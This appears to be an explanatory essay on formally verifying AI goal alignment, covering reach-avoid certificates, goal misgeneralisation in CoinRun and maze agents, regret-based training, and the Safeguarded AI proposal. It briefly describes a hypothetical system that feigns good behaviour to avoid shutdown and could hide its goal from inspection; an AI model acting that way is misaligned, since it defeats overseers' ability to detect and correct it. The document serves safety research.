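# Formal verification of goal alignment and the limits of certifying properties over uncountable state spaces

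## What it takes to prove a property of every state

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every situation that a model of the system allows. Engineers first applied it to computer hardware and software. Some AI safety researchers want to extend it to goal alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goal its developers intended. Testing is poorly suited to this because a system may behave well in every situation tested and pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. Proof is difficult too, because models of physical systems describe situations with real numbers, such as a position or a speed. Such models contain more situations than anyone could list, and the proof has to cover them all.

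The developers of a household robot trained it to drive to its charger when the battery runs low, and in every training room the charger stood beside a red wall. In those rooms, a robot that has learned to go to the red wall makes the same movements and earns the same reward as one that has learned to go to the charger, so no test there can tell them apart. They behave differently once somebody moves the charger away from the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this failure goal misgeneralisation and demonstrated it in game-playing agents. The agent keeps its skills out of distribution (in situations unlike those sampled in training and testing) but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The word "goal" implies nothing about the robot's inner workings, since the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires only that the robot can reach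 the charger, does not do so, and behaves consistently with some other goal.

### The parts of a proof

To prove anything about the robot, one first has to write the robot and its surroundings down as mathematics. A state describes one situation completely, for instance by the robot's position, its heading, its battery level and the position of the charger. The state space is the set of all states the model can be in. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and the world model describes how the state then changes. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, write the whole loop in one line:

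xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ), where uₜ = π(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, π is the policy, uₜ is the action it outputs, and ωₜ is a random disturbance (such as a slipping wheel) with a known probability distribution. The function f maps the state, action and disturbance to the next state.

The specification is the precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable. A common form is the reach-avoid property: arrive in a goal set (here, at the charger) without first entering an unsafe set (here, the stairs). Since disturbances are random, Žikelić and colleagues add a threshold p and require, for every initial state x₀, that

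P[the robot reaches the charger without first reaching the stairs] ≥ p.

Both halves of the definition are necessary, because a robot that never moves avoids the stairs without reaching the charger, and a robot that falls down the stairs may still end up at the charger. The definition requires nothing of the robot after it arrives, so a robot that docks and then falls down the stairs has satisfied it. It also sets no deadline, though one can be added. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) treats versions with and without a limit on the number of steps.

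In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build a general proposal for AI safety from these pieces and a verifier. The verifier establishes that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Ideally, it also issues a proof certificate that a simpler, independent program can check.

Whether the wall-seeking policy can be proved to reach the charger from every state depends on the world model. If the charger's position can vary between states, no such proof exists, because a state with the charger across the room is a counterexample. If the modeller treats "the charger stands by the red wall" as a fixed fact about rooms, the property can be proved. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a house where the charger stands somewhere else. Dalrymple and colleagues respond by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects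 relevant to the specification, including too many rather than too few where feasible. This is the right requirement, but it relies on the modeller to notice that chargers move.

### What tests can establish

A test examines one run from one starting state, but the claim that matters for safety is that the property holds for *every* initial state. One failing run refutes that claim, while passing runs prove it only if they cover every case. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that one can prove a function with finitely many inputs correct by trying every input. Edsger Dijkstra's claim in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none, is therefore strictly too strong.

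The exception is of limited use. Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It accepted 2⁵⁴ pairs of numbers, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that one has to reason from its internal structure instead.

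With real numbers, exhaustive testing fails even in principle. A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list, even an endless one. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but Georg Cantor discovered that the real numbers are not. *Basic Set Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a short proof. Suppose someone offers a complete list of the real numbers. Pick two entries, then the earliest two on the list that lie between them, then the earliest two between those, and so on. The lower entries increase towards a limit, a real number that appears nowhere on the list. So the robot's possible positions along a single wall are uncountable, and even an endless series of tests would miss almost all of them.

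The robot's computer can store only finitely many rounded numbers, but the multiplier example shows that finiteness helps little. Uncountability mainly affects which proof tools can be used. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, notes that model checking, the standard family of methods for exhaustively verifying models of programs, mostly deals with finite or countable state spaces, so it generally can't be applied without adaptation to a model with continuous, noisy, non-linear behaviour. A common workaround is to group the states into finitely many cells, which gives a finite abstraction.

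Tests can still give a statistical upper bound on the robot's failure rate. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, in rooms drawn at random from some population. If its true failure rate in that population is q, the probability of no failures is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when q ≈ 0.001. A robot that failed more than about 0.1% of the time would therefore have had less than a 5% probability of passing all 3,000 trials, so the developers can report 0.1% as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

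In that sentence, 0.1% is how often the robot fails, and 95% is the confidence level, meaning how often the statistical procedure would produce a correct bound if repeated on fresh samples. Dalrymple and colleagues reason more loosely that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This evidence supports only a weak "probably", because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. At 95% confidence, the bound would be about three failures per million miles.

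The larger weakness is that the bound applies only to rooms like those sampled. If the charger stood by the red wall in every sampled room, the wall-seeking robot would pass all 3,000 trials. The 0.1% bound would be valid for rooms like those, but the failure rate with the charger moved could be 100%. Running 3 million trials in the same rooms would tighten the bound a thousandfold without fixing this problem. Populations also change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million clean miles would then no longer be representative of current traffic.

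Even within the sampled population, the bound applies only to the average failure rate. A rate of 0.05% could describe a robot that fails once in 2,000 attempts wherever it starts, or one that always fails from one starting position in 2,000. The reach-avoid property with p = 0.999 rules out the second robot because it requires 99.9% success from each initial state.

### Checking a certificate and finding one

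A simple example shows how a finite argument can cover a continuum of states. Suppose the robot is in a straight corridor 10 metres long, with the charger at one end and the stairs just beyond the other. Let x be the robot's distance from the charger in metres. The robot counts as docked once x is 0.5 or less. Suppose also that, in the world model, the policy reduces x to 0.8x at every step.

Whenever the distance x is above 0.5, one step reduces it by 0.2x, which is more than 0.1. The distance never rises, so the robot never reaches the stairs. It has to fall by at most 9.5 metres before the robot docks, so docking takes no more than 95 steps. The algebra proves both properties for every starting point in the corridor without testing any of them.

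The distance is a proof certificate here. Abate uses "certificate" to mean a function that assigns each state a value, usually a real number, and satisfies rules that imply the property. In the corridor, the rule is that the distance falls by at least 0.1 per step until the robot docks.

Checking the function was quick because it was already given, but finding one is harder. If a table stands between the robot and its charger, the robot's straight-line distance to the charger rises as it drives around the table. Distance then no longer works as a certificate, even though the robot still docks every time. The length of the remaining route might work instead. For a neural network steering through a cluttered flat on slipping wheels, no one can identify the right function by inspection, and Abate describes constructing it as the practical crux of the whole approach. A failed search is inconclusive,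 since the robot may be fine and the certificate merely hard to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than recognising the needle, and they estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. The search can use any method, including a neural network that nobody understands, because a wrong candidate should fail the check. To trust the result, people then only need to understand the checker. I would apply this argument to continuous systems only with caution.

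When the candidate function is itself a neural network, proving that its value falls from every state again means proving a claim about uncountably many states. In the method Abate describes, an automated solver for logical and arithmetic constraints checks that claim, and the solver is far longer than a few hundred lines of code.

### Sound, complete and tight

The bound of 95 steps is correct but much larger than necessary, or, in the field's terms, sound but not tight. Starting from the far end of the corridor, multiplying the distance by 0.8 at each step brings it below 0.5 metres after 14 steps.

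A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, relative to the stated model and specification. It is complete if it can certify every true one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines both terms in nearly these words. Usage varies slightly. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a solver may answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and soundness concerns only the answer "holds", so a false "violated" counts against completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine. Both definitions exclude a false "holds", which is the dangerous error for someone deciding whether to let the robot loose near a staircase.

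A bound can be sound and still be useless. "The probability of failure is at most 1" is a sound bound for every robot, including one heading for the stairs. Read literally, it even meets level 9 on the scale from 0 to 10 by which Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers, since that level requires only that the true probability not exceed the stated one, though they obviously intend something stronger. A useful bound must also be tight, meaning close to the true value, and a sound method can fail to produce one even when the system is perfectly safe. *FAME* (2026) describes how this usually happens. The method computes ranges that certainly enclose the true values, but the ranges are too wide, so the verifier returns "don't know" for a property that in fact holds.

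A loose bound can also weaken what a proof implies about the real house. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for specifications with a deadline. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification within n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the corridor robot's guarantee drops from certainty to about 91% with the proved deadline of 95 steps, but only to 98.6% with the true figure of 14 steps.

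Anyone who claims to have verified an AI system should be able to say what property they proved, over which model, how much work it took, and what kind of guarantee it gives. For the corridor robot, the property is docking within 95 steps without reaching the stairs. In the model, every step removes a fifth of the distance. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and its conclusion is certain within that model. The 3,000 trials need no model of how the robot moves, and they bound its average failure rate, at 95% confidence, for rooms like the ones in the sample.

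## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have trained real agents that fail in the same way as the invented robot that drives to the red wall. The best-known example plays CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies, and the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Each network received only the pixels on the screen and practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

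The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But in the training levels, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to distinguish this failure from goal misspecification, where the training objective doesn't capture what the developers want. A system can have both problems. A proof that the agent gets the coin would rule out the CoinRun failure, but it wouldn't help if getting the coin were the wrong goal to specify.

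### How far the failure extends

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomising its position in 2% of training levels made the agents pursue the coin far more reliably at test time, and randomising it in more levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

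This remedy is easy for anyone who knows which feature to vary. The CoinRun experimenters knew because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay constant in real training data, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and developers would have to anticipate which of them will change.

The two teams got slightly different results on how completely the original agent ignores the coin. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so both teams also measured how agents behaved when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, which suggests that the coin had some influence. Shah and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm and network, found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible.

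A simulated mouse failed in the same way after training in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. It still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When training varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent continued to rely on location unless the region was quite large. In another maze, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

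Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and is rewarded only for the chests it opens. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

Shah and colleagues report cases that show why a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, even though it could observe the penalties it received. It scored far worse than a random policy would have. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did little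 harm.

In a different game, only the length of play changed between training and testing. The agent had to collect apples while being chased by monsters, and it could collect shields for protection. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. When it played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Proving a property for only the first 25 steps would not have revealed this behavior.

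None of this shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it and say that such examples reveal little about its frequency. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the problem more systematically, with agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It treats the problem as one of predicting an agent's behaviour from its training.

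### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a mild case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked dialogues in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an arithmetic expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, as did all ten examples.

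*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes how language-model agents on long tasks could plausibly develop the same failure. Training on human feedback may reward work that looks correct over work that is correct, and a small gap between the two can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One possible remedy is to have a second model grade each step. According to the review, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics problems, where people can check individual steps, and doesn't show that step-by-step grading detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run.

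*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies a related problem, in which an agent starts with the right goal and gradually departs from it. Goal misgeneralisation can occur without such a change, as it did in the CoinRun agent, whose policy was the same before and after the researchers moved the coin.

### What a proof about CoinRun would have to cover

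Written out, the property that the CoinRun agent lacks is short. A level ends when the player hits an obstacle or after 1,000 steps, according to the rules in *CoinRun* (2023). For a family of levels L and a policy π, a proof would have to establish that

for every level ℓ in L, P[π reaches the coin in ℓ within 1,000 steps, before any collision] ≥ p.

This is the reach-avoid property with a deadline, and it must hold on every level in the family L. It is false for the original agent if L contains even one level where the agent reliably runs past the coin. Proving it for a better agent requires several things that the experiments didn't need.

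The developers first have to define L formally. If they put the coin at the right-hand end of every level in L, they would repeat the mistake of always placing the charger by the red wall. If L includes levels that no player could finish, no policy satisfies the property, so someone has to decide which levels to include.

The proof also needs a definition of the coin. This is easy inside the game because the program stores the coin's coordinates. But the network receives an image, so the world model has to include the code that draws the screen as well as the rules of movement. Outside a game, there may be no stored coordinates. A verbal description may not be enough either, since the maze with the yellow gem shows that one that seemed clear in training ("the yellow line") can become ambiguous.

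Finally, the bound has to hold in each level separately, and there are uncountably many levels if the coin's position can be any real number in a range. The experimental results are only averages over sampled levels. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs can exclude goal misgeneralisation, but that depends on people writing such statements for systems much harder to describe than CoinRun.

### Behaviour and internal goals

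The CoinRun property concerns only what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation is behavioural too. It compares two explanations of a run τ (the sequence of states and actions): that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, or from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

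p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where each side is the probability of the run under that explanation. The researchers computed both sides for scripted runs in a 20-by-20 grid. Runs that headed for the goal's old position came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. Runs that imitated a memorised route, with random moves elsewhere, scored 0.067. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so this is more a clarification of the concept than a practical detector.

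*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) instead uses internally represented goals, which include reward models that a network has explicitly learned and less explicit representations that play a similar role in its computation. This choice makes no difference to a proof over L, because two networks that act identically in every level of L perform equally well there, whatever their internals. It matters once the system leaves L or training continues.

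In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues studied an agent made up of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. "Go right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behavior in ordinary levels, so a proof about those levels would be valid for either policy and would imply nothing about levels with permeable walls. The proof would also cover only the current actor, and the critic's different preference could influence the next round of training.

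Shah and colleagues describe a more serious hypothetical case, in which one highly capable system does its task as intended and another has a different goal but behaves well because it knows that its developers would otherwise shut it down. The two are indistinguishable during training. A behavioural proof could still separate them if the world model included the circumstances in which the second system would stop cooperating, but if the modeller left them out, both systems could get the same certificate. Examining the networks' internal computation might then reveal the difference, though Shah and colleagues warn that selecting models this way could produce one that hides its goal from the examination as well.

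### Training against the worst level

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the training situations are compatible with both the intended objective and a substantially different one. The ambiguity can be partial, with a few training levels that distinguish the two objectives. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether a few such levels are enough for an agent to learn the intended objective, and found that it depends on what the training optimises.

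Their theory compares a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy earns a return under the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. Return is total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

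Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average return over the training levels, but in practice training stops short of the maximum, say within ε of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, and returns lie between 0 and 1, some policy meets this training standard and still pursues the proxy in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best possible average. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01, and a training process that tolerates an error of 0.01 may never correct this behaviour. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how likely training is to find it.

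The alternative is to minimise regret in the worst case. If V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, its regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and training tries to make even that regret small. A mouse that ignores its cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary will choose those levels however rare they were originally. Working with regret also avoids a problem with simply maximising the worst return. Some levels offer little reward to any policy, and an adversary looking for low returns could concentrate on those.

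Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if policies can observe which level they are in, every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, for any mix of levels. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

That conclusion has nearly the same form as the CoinRun property, because it holds for every level. It doesn't quite imply that the agent always gets the coin, since in a level where the best possible return is below ε, missing the coin lowers the return by less than ε. More seriously, the theorem applies only to policies that are already within ε of the optimum. Showing that a particular trained network is one of them requires bounding its regret in every level, which is the original verification problem.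 The theorem also assumes finitely many levels and states. Applying it in practice requires that developers can train in the distinguishing levels and that the reward there is reliable.

### What the trained agents did

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and evaluated each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

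In the corner and keys-and-chests worlds, standard training on a fixed mix of levels failed until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, it failed until about 1% were. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games. The regret-based methods, which store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them, all succeeded in the corner world at 1%. The most advanced combination, which also edited stored levels and used exact regret values, succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

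Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers could compute because these mazes are simple. Where that is impossible, the best score achieved so far has to serve as an estimate. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than standard training on keys and chests. When chests are scarce, the agent seldom reaches a high score by chance, so the estimate can make its regret look small on the levels it most needs to practise.

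The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. When the training mix contained none, the main version of the level-editing method failed because its edits never created any. A variant whose edits could create them was still able to prevent the failure. So in practice the guarantee depends on the adversary's search and its regret estimates, and the evidence that a trained agent succeeded is again an average over sampled levels. When the researchers kept a maze fixed and moved only the cheese, agents trained with the weaker methods succeeded for a smaller proportion of cheese positions.

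### Scoring agents with a certificate

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use a certificate to compare trained agents instead of training better ones. They consider sequences of reach-avoid tasks in which each task shifts the starting position, the goal or both by a fixed rule, for example one unit to the left. The environment has to be deterministic. Given some demonstration runs for the early tasks, a certificate of correct generalisation is a function C of the state and the task number that meets four conditions:

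1. C is at least zero at every safe state along a demonstration.
2. Within a task, C falls by more than a fixed amount ε at every step until the run reaches the goal, and never drops below zero on the way.
3. C is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

If such a function exists, every demonstration completes its task. The proof repeats the corridor argument with C in place of the distance, and condition 4 rules out unsafe states on the way. The proof doesn't use condition 3, the only one that links different tasks. The theorem therefore covers the demonstrations, which the researchers already have and could check directly, but proves nothing about unseen tasks.

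For unseen tasks, Subramanian and colleagues use the certificate as a score. They run an agent, count the states at which it violates the conditions, and rate agents with fewer violations as better at generalising. They tested ten reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated cars, a two-jointed arm and Fetch-Reach, a simulated seven-jointed robot arm. The agents trained on four or five tasks and faced six or fifteen new ones. In all experiments, algorithms with lower violation rates solved more of the new tasks. With obstacles to avoid, most algorithms did badly, and in some runs the agent violated the conditions at over 90% of states.

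The paper shows this correlation in plots but gives no coefficient, and part of it comes from the scoring rule, which counts every step after a collision as a violation. An agent that crashes early therefore gets a bad score and also fails the task. The method could still help locate the point in a run where progress stops, which a count of successes can't do.

The certificate is a neural network trained to approximately satisfy the four conditions, and nobody verified that it does satisfy them. Its training data included runs that hit obstacles, and no function can meet all the conditions on such a run, because condition 2 requires a value of at least zero at the same step where condition 4 requires a negative value. On the new tasks, the network receives task numbers it never saw in training, so the score depends on both the certificate and the agent generalising correctly. A certificate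 in the stricter sense, like the distance in the corridor, must satisfy its conditions at every state of the model.

The choice of tasks can also hide the CoinRun problem. In the Fetch-Reach tasks, the arm's starting position changes but the goal stays fixed. An arm that had learned to move to that location, regardless of where the goal was, could solve every new task.

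## The Safeguarded AI proposal and its critics

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad" online, has proposed using formal proof to control AI systems far more capable than the agents in CoinRun. He sketched the plan in December 2022 under the name Open Agency Architecture and later renamed it Safeguarded AI. Under this plan, a powerful AI system has no direct access to the world. It proposes a policy and a proof that the policy meets a specification, and people release the policy only if a checker accepts the proof.

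### The argument from universal quantification

Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, treats goal misgeneralisation as one of thirteen problems. Since passing tests leave the untested states open, he argues, only an argument for a universally quantified statement can exclude failures there. If S is the state space and G(s) means that the policy pursues the intended goal from state s, the statement is

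for every s in S, G(s).

The logic is correct. Testers can generalise from samples, as scientists do all the time, but they have to argue for the assumption that lets them do so. For instance, the assumption that a policy that works in one state also works in similar ones is itself a claim about every state.

Dalrymple also claims that people can make such arguments in practice, citing VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks. These proofs cover infinitely many inputs, but the properties are much simpler than goal alignment. A typical one is that small changes to an image don't change the label a network gives it. Dalrymple himself writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that a specification that mentions only a network's inputs and outputs can express this kind of robustness, but that physical safety also requires a model of the network's surroundings. VNN-COMP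 therefore shows that universally quantified proofs about networks are possible, but leaves open whether anyone can produce one about goals.

Dalrymple doesn't promise certainty. Nobody will know enough about the world, he writes, to prove that an unfortunate coincidence won't cause a catastrophe. What he hopes for are guaranteed bounds from stochastic model checking, which computes the probability that a random process meets a specification. His 2024 thesis states the target roughly as follows:

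for every C in I, P[the run starting from C is unsafe] ≤ p

Here I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. As in the reach-avoid property, the bound has to hold for each one separately. AI companies' pre-release evaluations instead sample a model's answers to a finite set of questions. Dalrymple points out that finding no problems in such a sample gives very little confidence about other prompts, and even less about "scaffolding", in which users build programs that call the model repeatedly.

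### An objection about coarse-graining

A commenter under the 2023 post doubted that such model checking was feasible even in principle. As the commenter understood it, a tool such as COOL-MC queries a trained network for its actions, uses the answers to build a Markov chain, which lists the states and the probabilities of moving between them, and then checks the chain. The commenter thought a model of the world would have too many states and actions for this, which seemed to leave two options. The verifier could run until its budget ran out and miss some state-action pairs, or it could group states and actions into coarser ones, making the result depend on the quality of the grouping.

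Dalrymple agreed with much of this. He wrote that verifying real systems involves coarse-graining uncountable state spaces into finite ones, that machine learning would probably produce most of the groupings, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintained that a finite computation can produce a probability bound that is sound for the original, uncountable model. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence in the policy, the policy stays in its box. He called this kind of failure "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for a runaway AI.

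The corridor robot shows how this can work. In its model, each step takes the robot from distance x to 0.8x, and the robot has docked once x is 0.5 metres or less. Suppose a verifier divides the corridor into one-metre cells and tracks only which cell the robot is in. From the cell between 3 and 4 metres, one step takes the robot to between 2.4 and 3.2 metres, so it may or may not leave the cell. Without the exact position, the verifier can't rule out that the robot stays in this cell forever, so it doesn't certify that the robot docks. This result is unhelpful, since the robot does dock, but the verifier hasn't certified anything false.

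Smaller cells solve the problem. From a cell that runs from a to a + w, one step takes the robot to 0.8(a + w) or less. It has certainly left the cell if

0.8(a + w) ≤ a, which is the same as w ≤ a/4.

This condition is strictest next to the charger, where a is 0.5 and w can be at most 0.125. If the verifier divides the remaining 9.5 metres into 76 cells of 12.5 centimetres, every step moves the robot to a cell nearer the charger. The robot therefore docks within 76 steps from any of the uncountably many starting points.

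The quality of the grouping determined whether the verifier could prove anything, but not whether the proof was correct. Soundness depends on how the verifier works out the moves between cells. If it had tested only the point x = 3.1 in the one-metre cell, it would have found that the robot moves to 2.48 and wrongly certified that the robot always leaves the cell. So a neural network may choose the cells, but a more reliable method has to bound the moves. A verifier that can't examine every state-action pair is still sound if it counts the unexamined pairs as failures. For systems with random disturbances, Dalrymple pointed the commenter to interval MDPs, which put a lower and an upper bound on each probability of moving between cells.

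The commenter found this answer convincing, but in it Dalrymple makes the large concession that he doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. The corridor needed 76 cells for one dimension, so ten dimensions at the same resolution would need 76¹⁰, or more than 6 × 10¹⁸. He expects powerful AI systems will have to search for certificates that combine several kinds of argument. In the 2024 thesis, for example, he imagines dividing an unbounded state space into finitely many cases and using induction to reduce the proof to a finite number of claims about bounded regions.

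He also thinks the search will depend on a good way to assemble world models from components, which he calls the hard part. He defends the claim that sound bounds are possible in finite time, but his reply doesn't settle whether anyone can find a useful bound for an important system with a feasible amount of computation.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

In 2024, Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a broader family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. Developers may use several world models or specifications at once, or probability distributions over them.

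The framework allows weaker guarantees than those Dalrymple defended in 2023. Developers can use a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. If they can't obtain either, they may use an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computing time. The estimate can still be too low when they stop the computation. A failure could then do more than leave developers without a usable policy, since people might release a dangerous one because its estimated risk looked low.

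Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This comparison is better evidence for modelling than for formal proof, because structural engineers calculate loads and add safety margins but don't usually prove theorems about a bridge.

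The 2024 thesis turns the framework into a workflow that Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper. AI systems of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. Other systems, possibly far beyond human ability, train the policy and search for a proof about it. A formally verified proof checker then accepts or rejects the result. People judge the model and the specification, which Dalrymple expects to be much simpler than a superhuman system's plan, and never have to judge the plan by how good it looks.

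One of his examples of a specification is, in words,

P[someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have come to harm if the AI had done nothing] < 10⁻⁴.

For the household robot, this means running the world model twice with the same random disturbances, once with the robot's policy and once with a robot that stands still. If a visitor trips on the stairs in both runs, the robot didn't cause the fall. The definition needs a world model that correctly predicts what would have happened if the robot had stood still, which nobody can observe directly. It also needs a formal definition of harm.

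### When no single probability is justified

World models need probabilities, and often nobody knows them. Suppose the robot takes ten steps along the edge of the stairs and will fall if it slips even once. Measurements of the floor suggest that the probability of slipping is between 0.1% and 0.3% per step, but give no reason to prefer any value in that range.

Dalrymple's answer is to use a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions that contains every distribution the modeller can't rule out. The guarantee has to hold for all of them, so the relevant figure is the highest probability of failure in the set K:

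max over P in K of P[the robot falls] = 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 3.0%

With the most favourable distribution, the figure would be 1.0%. The 3.0% bound still holds if the floor is more slippery in some places than others, provided that the probability at each step is at most 0.3%, whatever happened before. Researchers usually require a credal set to include all mixtures of its members. Including the mixtures doesn't change the bound, because a mixture's probability of failure lies between those of its components.

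A verifier using a credal set calculates with ordinary probabilities within each distribution in the set, then assumes the worst case across the distributions. Uncertainty about which distribution is correct is known as Knightian uncertainty. The worst-case treatment suits questions such as whether a child will leave a toy in the robot's path, for which nobody can defend a specific probability.

It is difficult to decide how large the set of models should be. If it is too small, it may not include the real world. If it allows any probability of slipping from 0% to 100%, the bound is 100% and no robot will pass. The choice is even harder when a superhuman system searches for policies, because it may find harmful plans that look harmless in most of the models. For every harmful plan the system could find, the set has to contain at least one model in which the harm shows up, and some useful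 plan also has to be acceptable in all the models. Whether such a set exists for large real-world problems is an open question, and much of the hope for the proposal depends on the answer.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools.

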